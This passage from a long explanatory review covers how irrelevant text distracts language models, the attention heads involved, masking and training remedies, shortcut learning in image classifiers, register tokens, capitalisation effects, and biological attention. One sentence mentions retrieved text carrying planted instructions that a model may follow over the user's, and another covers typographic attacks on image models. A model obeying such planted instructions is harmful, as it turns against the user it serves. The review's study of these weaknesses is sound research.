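Even unrelated text lowered every score, though it also made the inputs longer, which may account for some of the drop. Adding a random conversation lowered the score far more on the retail test than on AIME, possibly because the retail task is itself a conversation and the model has to work out which earlier messages are relevant.

The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues highlight overstates the typical effect. It is the result for the weakest model they tested, and it is based on a harmonic mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. That model's score on the retail test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of its eleven scores fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%. All the models in the study date from 2025.

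Access to tools such as document search improved models' accuracy when the input contained no distractors but reduced it when distractors were present. An early mistake could lead a model to search for the wrong thing and so add more irrelevant text to its input. Retrieved text can also contain planted instructions, which a model may follow instead of the user's.

Lee and colleagues also found lower accuracy in longer reasoning when distractors were present. In *BrainBench* (2026), eight models averaged 70% on simple questions overloaded with irrelevant detail. That figure alone does not show how many questions they would have answered correctly without the detail.

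### Why "Berlin" becomes less likely

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces how irrelevant text affects the internal processing of models that complete simple factual sentences. Its main example is "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how putting different texts before this sentence changes the logit of "Berlin" as the next word.

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
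|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If no other logit changed, a drop of 1.1 in the logit for "Berlin" would cut its odds against any other word to about a third. The longer sentence about computers does almost as much harm as the false statement about Munich.

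Copying alone cannot explain this. If a head copies "computers" to the end of the prompt, the logit of "computers" rises and "Berlin" gets a smaller share of the probability, but the logit of "Berlin" itself need not change. Kukreja and colleagues therefore followed the computation through the layers:

1. Feed-forward layers add related information to the vector at "Germany", and also to the vector at "Computers". The information at "Germany" stays almost the same when the sentence about computers comes first.
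2. Some attention heads copy content from "Computers" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. To test this, the researchers replaced the value a head read from one word but kept its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word.
3. Heads in the middle layers look for a suitable answer, such as a city. They largely ignore unrelated text, giving it about 1% of their weight, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the context.
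4. Other heads, mostly in the later layers, attend to the irrelevant sentence and contribute less to "Berlin" than they do without it. Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads.

The researchers identified intrusion heads with a score that multiplies a head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to the correct answer. Reduced support for the answer is therefore part of the definition, but the definition doesn't specify which tokens the reduction comes from.

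The researchers split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from all other tokens. The table shows the changes, summed over twenty intrusion heads in each model and averaged over many factual questions.

| Model | Support for words in the distractor | Part from the irrelevant text | Support for the correct answer | Part from the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
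| GPT-2 XL | +7.08 | +5.22 | −2.95 | −0.04 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +2.21 | +1.51 | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.32 | +2.19 | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.29 | +0.15 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.28 | +0.09 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

The vectors read from "Computers" therefore hardly count against "Berlin". The loss occurs because the other tokens, mainly those of the question, contribute less.

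Irrelevant text may change the answer partly because any attention weight on "Computers" has to come from other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant text gained 0.25 of the weight, including 0.09 from words expressing the relation, such as "capital". In Llama, nearly all the weight came from the opening marker, so the question's words lost little. Llama's largest loss was in what the heads read from the last position, which suggests that earlier layers had already changed the vector there.

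The copying in step 2 does not seem to direct intrusion heads to the irrelevant text. Removing the copied content from those heads' queries barely changed their attention, but replacing the keys and values of the irrelevant words with those of neutral filler helped in several models. The intrusion heads therefore appear to read the sentence about computers directly, and the four steps are not a single chain.

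This account is well supported for the heads that Kukreja and colleagues examined, but those heads' direct contributions do not explain the whole effect. In Llama, an irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 on average, while the direct contribution of the twenty heads fell by only 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' direct contribution fell by 2.95 but the final logit fell by only 0.38, so other components must have offset most of the loss. Intrusion heads can also act indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Restoring the heads' original outputs in Llama recovered 24% of the lost logit, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads.

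### Words that gain probability by appearing

Irrelevant text in a prompt also makes a model more likely to output words from that text. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. In one example, a model completes a statement about the colour of mangoes on the inside. Adding a statement that bananas are white on the inside makes "white" more likely, and adding "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" makes "Ottawa" more likely. Even adding the single word "Promotion" makes that word more likely. All five models in the study showed the effect.

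Entrainment only requires a word to have appeared earlier in the prompt, whereas copying by induction heads also requires a repeated cue. Meaning still affects how strong entrainment is. False statements such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of their words more than true statements did.

A word from the distractor typically became 10 to 100 times more probable, but its probability started between 0.001% and 0.1%. Even the largest of these increases leaves the word at about 10%. Entrainment alone will therefore rarely make a model answer "Ottawa" to a question about mangoes, though it matters more when the distractor word is a plausible answer.

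Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to between 3% and 10% of attention heads. Setting these heads' outputs to zero made the models answer much as they did without the distractor.

Entrainment heads and intrusion heads seem to be mostly different heads. Kukreja and colleagues compared their 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 with 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had found for questions about capitals. No head was on both lists, but two random lists of these lengths would also have no head in common about half the time. Location is stronger evidence, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

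### Masking ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues used intrusion heads to make models more resistant to distractors without retraining. They chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded heads that also retrieve useful facts. In these heads, they blocked attention from the last position to the context. Softmax then redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens. If a head had given 0.4 of its weight to the sentence about computers, the weights on all other tokens would be multiplied by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This removes the distractor's content from the head's output and increases the question's contribution.

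The researchers chose the heads once for each model, using factual questions, and tested the same heads on four other tasks. They measured recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that the mask restored. Llama solved 64% of GSM-IC problems without a distractor, 47% with one, and 59% with both a distractor and the mask. The mask recovered 12 of the 17 lost points, or 71%.

The table gives average recovery for models with about 7 billion parameters. PubMedQA consists of questions about medical abstracts. The last column shows a different intervention, which patches the residual stream near the end of the network.

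| Task | Mask on about ten heads | Mask on twenty heads | Patched internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The twenty-head mask did worse because it included heads that also read useful context. The average of 56.9% for the smaller mask may be too high. An appendix that compares all three interventions under the same conditions gives the smaller mask's recovery on PubMedQA as 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

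The mask's benefit also varied widely within tasks. With eight irrelevant paragraphs, the mask raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 18% to 47%. With four, it left accuracy at 44%. Accuracy without irrelevant paragraphs was 68%.

Someone has to specify which tokens are context, and the mask then blocks the chosen heads' access to all of them, useful or not. A search system can mark the passages it has retrieved, but in the soap problem the distractor is between facts that the answer requires. Anyone who marks only the sentence about the neighbour has already identified it as irrelevant and could delete it instead.

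When the context contained only the right answer, masking a related set of twenty heads reduced the answer's probability by less than 3%. But when helpful and irrelevant text appeared together, as they usually do in search results, masking all of it lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. On PubMedQA, adding one supposedly irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the ten-head mask lowered it to 57%.

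Patching undoes nearly all the damage from the distractor. For every word of the answer, it replaces the vector at the last position with the one from a run without the distractor. This has no practical use, because the run without the distractor already gives the clean answer. The high recovery is unsurprising, since the replacement happens just before the last two layers, when the model has done most of its computation. It shows that the damage can still be reversed at that point, but gives little evidence of where it began.

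When Kukreja and colleagues restored the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the network, they recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. This replacement, made earlier in the network, was less selective because it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful context in those four models.

### Removing distractors from the prompt

Deleting irrelevant text before the model processes it requires no access to the model's internals. Du and colleagues did this on long inputs by having the model copy out the relevant passages first. According to Niu and colleagues, Yoran and colleagues (2023) filtered out irrelevant passages with a separate model that judges whether one text follows from another.

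A filter that keeps only passages containing the answer can also remove helpful text. "The capital of France is Paris" does not name Germany's capital, but it raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8 by showing what kind of answer the sentence needs. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top answers included "love" and "football". After they added a sentence about Russia and Russian before the prompt, the top answers shifted to "Spanish".

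Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text is less reliable than Shi and colleagues' early results suggested. When Lee and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 4B with random conversations as distractors, the model's average score fell from 34.8 to 32.6.

### Training with distractors

Training with distractors can make a model much more resistant to them, sometimes without reducing its accuracy on problems without them. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 30,000 GSM-DC problems, using different numbers of distractors. The table shows how often every step of the solution was correct on problems of up to 15 steps, the maximum length used in training.

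| Training problems | Tested with distractors | Tested without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Few distractors | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| A moderate number | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Many distractors | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| A mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Training with few distractors lowered scores on clean problems by almost 15 points, but training with many did not lower them. These results may not apply to larger models or ordinary text, because they come from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a single kind of computer-generated problem.

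The improvement also shrank on longer solutions. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, the model trained with many distractors got 18.6% right, compared with 13.2% for the one trained with none. Yang and colleagues raised the 18.6% to 24.2% by generating several possible next steps at a time with the model and using a separately trained model to select the most promising ones.

Lee and colleagues had less success with more varied material. When they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on examples with distractors, its average score with random conversations fell from 34.8 to 21.7. They attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier skills. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 39.2, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information in the prompt raised it to 40.8.

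The same reward seems to help more against random documents, though by less than the paper reports. Lee and colleagues report an average score of 55.5, up from 38.1 with rewards for correct answers alone, but the eleven individual scores in their table have a harmonic mean of only 44.7.

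## Misleading cues in images and text

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong part of its input. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the label, even one that isn't what the task is about, which researchers call a shortcut. If most training photographs of butterflies also show flowers, a classifier can lower its error by detecting flowers, and it may then fail to recognize a butterfly on a wall.

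Relying on a misleading cue is a different problem from distraction. Codex was distracted: it could solve the soap problem until an extra sentence was added. A classifier that detects flowers is doing what its training rewarded, and it may do so very consistently. Sharper attention would not help, because it could concentrate more weight on the flowers.

Shortcuts also occur in practical systems. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia partly from metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's accuracy in recognizing baby pacifiers differed by 62.1 percentage points depending on whether a baby was in the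 picture.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a standard test of this problem that requires a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its 4,795 training images combine photographs of birds with backgrounds from a separate collection, according to *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). Most birds appear in their usual habitat. The group shares in the table come from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024).

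| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 images (73%) | 184 images (4%) |
| Waterbird | 56 images (1%) | 1,057 images (22%) |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on the other 240.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on this data. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 74.9%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so if the worst group is waterbirds on land, its 25% error rate lowers the average by only 0.3 points. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the more useful measure of whether a network depends on the background.

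### What retraining the last layer recovers

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network failed mostly because it gave the background too much influence, not because it had never learned to recognise the birds. They replaced only the trained network's last layer, which turns its features into a score for each class. They trained the new layer on held-out images in which all four groups were equally common.

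Suppose the last layer adds 2 to the waterbird score if the bird is a waterbird and 3 if the background is water, and subtracts the same amounts for a landbird and a land background. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. If retraining the layer changes the weights to 3 and 1, the score becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and the network classifies the bird correctly using the same features. These numbers are invented, but the real network's scores were close to the sum of a bird part and a background part.

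| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Training on a balanced subset | not given | 89.1% |
| Training that gives more weight to the worst groups | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The balanced subset can contain at most 224 images because the smallest group has only 56, yet it recovers most of the lost accuracy. The other two methods lower average accuracy because the background predicts the label in most of the images used to compute it.

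These remedies require someone to know what the shortcut is and to label at least some images by group. They also may not remove the shortcut completely. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a similar gain on Waterbirds. On images of skin lesions, however, the method raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch in the picture from 64.4% to 85.8% but significantly lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch.

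### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image and has no attention layers, so reliance on backgrounds is not specific to attention. A vision transformer could in principle do better, because its heads can give background patches almost no weight, or worse, because they can also carry background information to any other patch in a single step.

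The experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues do not show whether a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer relies less on backgrounds. They pretrained the transformer on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images than the one they used for ResNet-50, so any difference between the two could come from the data instead of the architecture. A fair comparison would train both on the same images and report worst-group accuracy.

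Results on texture suggest that ResNet-50 and the vision transformer share a weakness. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, ResNet-50 classified it by shape in only 21.4% of cases, whereas people usually go by shape. Retraining the last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, and the same retraining made the vision transformer rely more on shape. Training all of ResNet-50 on such images raised the figure to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore lies in the features that the last layer uses.

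### Testing a heat map by editing the image

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations* shows several heat maps for CLIP that miss the bird, which is a reason to suspect that the model didn't use it. When a heat map does cover the bird, that is much weaker evidence that the model used it, because the vectors at the bird's position may also contain information about the water.

Editing the image directly tests whether a network depends on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced each background with plain grey, left the bird unchanged, and tested several networks whose training images differed in how often the bird matched its background.

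| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bird matches background in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird matches background in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird matches background in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the second row, removing the background raised accuracy by almost 20 points, so the background had caused many of the errors. No heat map could have established this. In the first three rows, the harm also grows with the strength of the correlation in training, as expected of a learned shortcut.

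The network in the last row saw only grey backgrounds in its Waterbirds training, so it could not have learned the correlation there, but real backgrounds still lowered its worst-group accuracy to 75.2%. Earlier training on ordinary photographs may have taught it some birds' habitats, or the unfamiliar scenery may have distracted it. A single edit therefore shows that a model depends on something, but not whether the cause is a shortcut or distraction.

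Removing a shortcut from an image can also introduce a new cue. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out a handwritten 0 or 1 that served as the shortcut. They warn that a network might treat the empty area as evidence for a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

### High-norm patches and register tokens

Heat maps from vision transformers often have bright spots on empty sky or a plain wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to patches whose output vectors are about ten times as long as the others. They called these high-norm tokens, because a vector's norm is its length. In the largest version of DINOv2, 2.37% of patches produced them. These tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and mostly where a patch closely resembled its neighbours.

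Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read information from single patches. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal patches and 22.8% of the time for high-norm patches. But they identified the type of aircraft in the image 17.1% of the time from a normal patch and 79.1% of the time from a high-norm one. The researchers concluded that the model reuses patches with little local information to store information about the whole image.

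To fix this, the researchers added a few register tokens to the input. These are learned vectors that do not correspond to any part of the image, and the model discards them at the end. Models trained with registers no longer had the high-norm patches. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but a method that locates objects from its patch vectors improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. Cleaner maps do not always help, since the same method got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

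Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to move high-norm tokens without retraining the model. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward layer seemed to drive these tokens to form. The researchers copied each neuron's strongest activation to a chosen position and set its activation to zero everywhere else. This let them move the high-norm tokens to any patch, or to an extra token outside the image.

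Jiang and colleagues also moved high-norm tokens to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image to change how a model classifies it. A high-norm patch loses most of its local content, so moving the high-norm tokens onto the written word hides it. They report a 43% improvement in robustness, though the method requires the word's location.

### Empty tokens or summaries of the image

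Whether high-norm tokens carry a useful summary depends partly on the model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the classification test on several architectures. The table shows how accurately a classifier identified an ImageNet picture from one patch.

| Model | Normal patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
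| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The results from the first three models support Darcet and colleagues. The small DINOv2 has no true outliers, so its "high-norm" patches are just the 2% of ordinary patches with the longest vectors. Swin and PVT process the image at several scales, and in PVT the high-norm patches carry less information about the class than normal ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in the large DINOv2 that received heavy attention without having unusually long vectors, so a bright spot in an attention map is not always a high-norm token.

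Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that high-norm patches mainly carry texture and background. They used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors into features and removed the five most active ones. This lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17% for registers but only 0.31% for high-norm patches.

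This is weak evidence against the summary account, because Varma and colleagues used the small DINOv2, which lacks true outliers. Removing the five least active register features did almost as much damage (47.05%), so the effect cannot depend much on what the removed features represent.

A classifier may succeed by using information that the model itself does not use. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses it when they set the register neurons to zero, which reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. However, they report that the large activations can be supplied as a bias in the attention layers instead of as a token. A fixed bias could absorb attention weight from idle heads, as sinks do in language models, but it could not summarise a particular image. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because a high-norm token may contain a summary while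 the model depends mainly on the token's large, nearly constant components.

Registers can also be trained to carry a summary. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to each image in a sequence and uses them to exchange information between images.

Models that process images and text also have attention sinks, both at the opening marker and on visual tokens with little information. *BOS Summary* tests whether giving the marker some content makes it more useful. At one layer, the method lets the marker attend to the whole image and question, which the causal mask normally prevents. Average accuracy on four tests rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four models, compared with step-by-step prompting alone. The change also moved attention from the marker to the rest of the prompt, so the summary may not be the only reason for these small gains.

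### Capital letters in a prompt

Text also has surface cues, such as capital letters. A language model receives text as tokens, not as letter shapes, and changing a word's case changes its tokens. For example, Llama 3 represents "running" as one token, "RUNNING" as two and "RuNnInG" as five.

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed the case of the correct answer wherever it appeared in a prompt and put the rest in lower case. The table shows accuracy, with the share of attention on the answer in brackets. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and ARC is a set of science questions.

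| Model and test | Normal text | Answer in capitals | Answer in alternating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 29.6% (1.7%) | 44.4% (2.2%) | 21.1% (2.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 39.1% (3.7%) | 41.7% (5.0%) | 32.6% (5.9%) |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 29.8% (2.0%) | 45.1% (3.7%) | 22.0% (3.5%) |
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 75.2% (3.0%) | 84.6% (4.9%) | 61.5% (4.6%) |

Capitals and alternating case both attracted attention, but capitals raised accuracy and alternating case lowered it. Putting only the correct option of a multiple-choice question in capitals gives a strong hint, so the gains do not show that capitals improve a model's focus in general. When Dillitzer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B which word in a neutral sentence it had mainly focused on, it named the capitalised word 93.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the same words in normal text.

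The researchers report that the shift in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at layer 24, late in the network. Alternating case raised the answer's share of attention there by 2.78 percentage points on average and by 18.9 points in one head. Capitals raised it by 1.1 points. The researchers' overall figure for capitals, which they say comes from the final layer, is higher, at 2.05 points. Layer 24 therefore cannot be the peak for capitals unless the two figures come from different texts or calculations.

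The effect nearly vanished in two reasoning models, and Dillitzer and colleagues attribute this to the models' reasoning. But they measured attention before the models had generated any tokens, so no reasoning had taken place. The models' stable accuracy is uninformative too, because they scored only 3.7% and 0.3% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance. The test probably failed to record most of their final answers.

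In models that process both text and images, changing the case of the text reduced the image's share of attention by about 12%, averaged over four models and all the casing schemes.

### Whether the surrounding text is starved of attention

Dillitzer and colleagues argue that alternating case does harm because the extra weight on the answer leaves too little on the context for the model to make sense of it, but their own results are evidence against this.

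For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, alternating case reduced the average share of attention left for all other text only slightly, from 96.3% to 94.1%. A few heads lost far more, but the study does not test whether those heads caused the errors.

Mistral is a clearer counterexample. On both tests in the table, capitals took more attention from the surrounding text than alternating case did, yet accuracy rose with capitals and fell with alternating case. On HumanEval, a programming test, alternating case attracted the most attention of any scheme, and Qwen's success rate rose from 11.9% to 15.1%. Putting everything in lower case barely changed attention but raised the success rate more, to 17.0%.

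A simpler explanation is that alternating case makes the answer itself hard to read, because it breaks familiar words into unusual pieces. At layer 24, the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors and those for normal text was 0.34 with alternating case and 0.50 with capitals, where 1 means the same direction. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since disrupted attention could also change the vectors.

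The number of tokens does not seem to explain the whole shift in attention. Dillitzer and colleagues report that the shift persisted in a subset of sentences where that number stayed the same. They say the tokens themselves were also unchanged, but that cannot be right, because the model would then have received the same input.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the model on alternating-case text with the attention weights from the normal text, using words that split into the same number of tokens in both versions. Accuracy should recover if starvation caused the errors and stay low if the unusual tokens did.

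## How biological attention selects and why it is distractible

People and animals also overlook things that matter and react to things that don't. Neuroscientists often explain this with biased competition, a theory Desimone and Duncan proposed in 1995. When the eyes rest on one spot, a person can use only part of what reaches the retina, such as by reporting it or reaching for it, so objects compete for processing. *Selective visual processing across competition episodes* describes two influences that bias the competition. One is the current task, so someone waiting for a blue taxi favours blue objects. The other is salience, the tendency of a stimulus to stand out whatever the task, as a flashing light does.

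According to *Event-Related Potentials Dissociate Effects of Salience and Space in Biased Competition*, the theory attributes this limit to the structure of the visual cortex. Many neurons in its later areas respond to a large region of the visual field, called the receptive field. If two objects fall inside a neuron's receptive field, it can respond to both only with a single firing rate. *Attention modulates human visual responses to objects by tuning sharpening* reports that attending to a stimulus raises the response to it by about 30%, and that similar or neighbouring stimuli compete more strongly. Language models also have the most trouble with distractors that resemble the evidence.

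### The normalisation model

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, turned this competition into a formula:

response = (A × E) / (S + σ)

E is the stimulus drive, the response a neuron would give to the stimulus alone. A is the attention gain, which is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that represent the attended place or feature. S is the suppressive drive, an average of A × E over many neurons with different preferences. σ is a positive constant. A neuron fires only if the result exceeds a threshold, which the example below omits.

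Suppose one pattern of dots moves up and another moves down, both inside the receptive field of a neuron that prefers upward motion. Each pattern gives a drive of 10 to the neurons that prefer its direction and none to the others. S is the average drive across these two groups of neurons, σ is 1, and attention doubles the drive from one pattern. When both patterns are present and attention is on the upward one, the neuron's response is 20 / (15 + 1) = 1.25. The last two columns show the same neuron's response when the drive is 0.1 and when σ is removed.

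| Patterns | Attention | Drive of 10 | Drive of 0.1 | Any drive, no σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up only | elsewhere | 1.67 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Up and down | elsewhere | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Up and down | on up | 1.25 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Up and down | on down | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The downward pattern does not excite this neuron, but it adds to the suppression and so lowers the response. Attention to the upward pattern partly restores the response, and attention to the downward pattern lowers it further. Recordings from monkeys show the same changes.

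The model can also explain why two experiments seemed to disagree. In one, attention mainly raised responses to stimuli of intermediate contrast and had little effect at high contrast. In the other, it raised responses by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast. Reynolds and Heeger point out that the first experiment used small stimuli. If attention covers a wider area than the stimulus, the gain multiplies both the drive and the suppression, so it cancels when the drive is much larger than σ. If the stimulus is large and attention is narrow, much of the suppression comes from unattended neurons, so the gain does not cancel.

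However, the researchers adjusted the model's settings to resemble the recordings, and they say new experiments must test whether the width of attention really differed. Lindsay (2020) writes in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* that other models, including some based on the brain chemical acetylcholine, can reproduce many of the same neural effects.

### Drive, gain and pool compared with softmax

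Softmax has almost the same form, since it divides each score's exponential by a sum of exponentials. Adding to a score multiplies its exponential, so adding 0.69 doubles the exponential, which has the same effect as an attention gain of 2.

| Normalisation model | Softmax attention |
|---|---|
| Stimulus drive, which rises with contrast | Exponential of the score |
| Gain that multiplies the drive | Any addition to the score |
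| Average over a neighbourhood of places and features | Sum over every token the head can attend to |
| Constant σ | None in the standard formula |
| A firing rate for each neuron | A weight for each token, used to average the value vectors |

The softmax denominator is a sum, so it grows without limit as tokens are added. The normalisation model instead averages over a neighbourhood, so suppression stops growing once stimuli of a given strength fill that neighbourhood, and stimuli outside it add nothing. The model therefore does not produce the dispersion that affects softmax on long inputs.

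The constant σ lets every response be small at once. In the first table, a drive of 0.1 produces almost no response, but without σ it produces the same response as a drive of 10. *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* notes that σ also prevents division by zero when there is no stimulus. The learned constant in gpt-oss likewise lets all of a head's weights be small. But whether σ keeps a response small depends on the stimulus's strength, not its relevance, so a bright, irrelevant light still produces a large response. A softmax score, by contrast, already depends on how well the token matches the query.

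This similarity does not show that the brain computes self-attention. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) proposes how circuits between the cortex and the thalamus could do so using divisive normalisation, but the proposal is not evidence that they do.

### Attentional capture

In attentional capture, a salient stimulus that is irrelevant to the task draws attention. Lindsay describes an experiment by van Zoest and Donk in which people who had to look at a particular target in an array sometimes looked at a more salient distractor instead. Flashing an irrelevant object can also draw attention without eye movement, and this affects processing for about 80 to 130 milliseconds after the object appears.

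*Deconstructing Interocular Suppression* describes a version of the normalisation model in which a salient distractor could outweigh the target. The model multiplies the drive from each stimulus by two gains, one set by the person's goal and one set by the stimulus. If the goal doubles the drive from the target and salience triples the drive from an equally strong distractor, the distractor's drive ends up 1.5 times the target's.

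### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss an obvious event because they are attending to something else. In Simons and Chabris's experiment, viewers watched two teams of three people passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. A person in a gorilla costume walked into the game and pounded their chest. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* reports that only 42% of viewers in a representative condition said they noticed it. Some versions used a woman with an umbrella instead, and *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that viewers missed the event 46% of the time overall.

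Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, found that keeping an unexpected object visible for two or three times as long hardly changed how many people noticed it. Those who noticed it did so soon after it appeared.

The word "blindness" may overstate the failure. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* tested people who said they had noticed nothing unusual. They tended to answer "no" when unsure, but as a group they could still report the unexpected object's location, colour and shape better than chance, so their brains had evidently processed some of the information. Guo and colleagues' classifiers likewise recovered the current value from language models that had answered with an old one, though that experiment did not show that the models could use the information.

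### How load changes distraction

Nilli Lavie's load theory explains why people sometimes ignore distractors easily and sometimes cannot. In her 1995 experiments, people looked for one of two target letters while another letter appeared off to the side. A side letter that called for the opposite response slowed them down when the target appeared alone, but had little effect when the target was among several other letters. Lavie concluded that people process distractors with whatever perceptual capacity the task doesn't use, so they process distractors less when the display is demanding.

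A heavy load on memory has the opposite effect. Lavie and colleagues found in 2004 that distractors interfered more when people had to remember a list of digits at the same time. According to the theory, people need working memory to maintain the task's priorities.

Distraction in language models looks more like the second case. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, distractors did more harm when the solution took more steps. This is only an analogy, because extra steps also give a model more chances to use a wrong number.

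*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* reports that a network with feedback connections qualitatively reproduces both the perceptual load effect and inattentional blindness. This suggests that neither requires anything unique to brains, but a qualitative match cannot show that the causes are the same in the network and the brain.

### Why some distractibility is useful

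An animal that never noticed anything outside its current task would miss predators and unexpected food. Suppose a grazing animal loses one second of feeding each time it looks up at a rustle, and one rustle in a thousand is a predator. Looking up is worthwhile if noticing the predator prevents a loss worth more than a thousand seconds of feeding, even though the other 999 rustles distract the animal needlessly.

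The brain has systems that could serve this purpose. Lindsay describes neurons in the brain stem that release norepinephrine across much of the brain and seem to raise general alertness. Performance on difficult tasks tends to peak at a medium level of alertness. The short duration of capture also fits the argument, because checking a possible threat is worth losing a tenth of a second.

But the argument shows only that some sensitivity to unexpected events is worth having, not that people have the best amount or that every distraction is a by-product of this useful sensitivity. People can also miss conspicuous unexpected events, as the gorilla experiment showed.

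### Stable focus and flexible switching

Many psychologists think the flexibility to switch goals also makes people distractible. *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* compares holding a goal to a ball resting in a basin. A deep basin keeps the ball in place when distractions push it, but moving the ball to another goal's basin then takes more effort. A shallow basin makes switching easier and distraction more likely.

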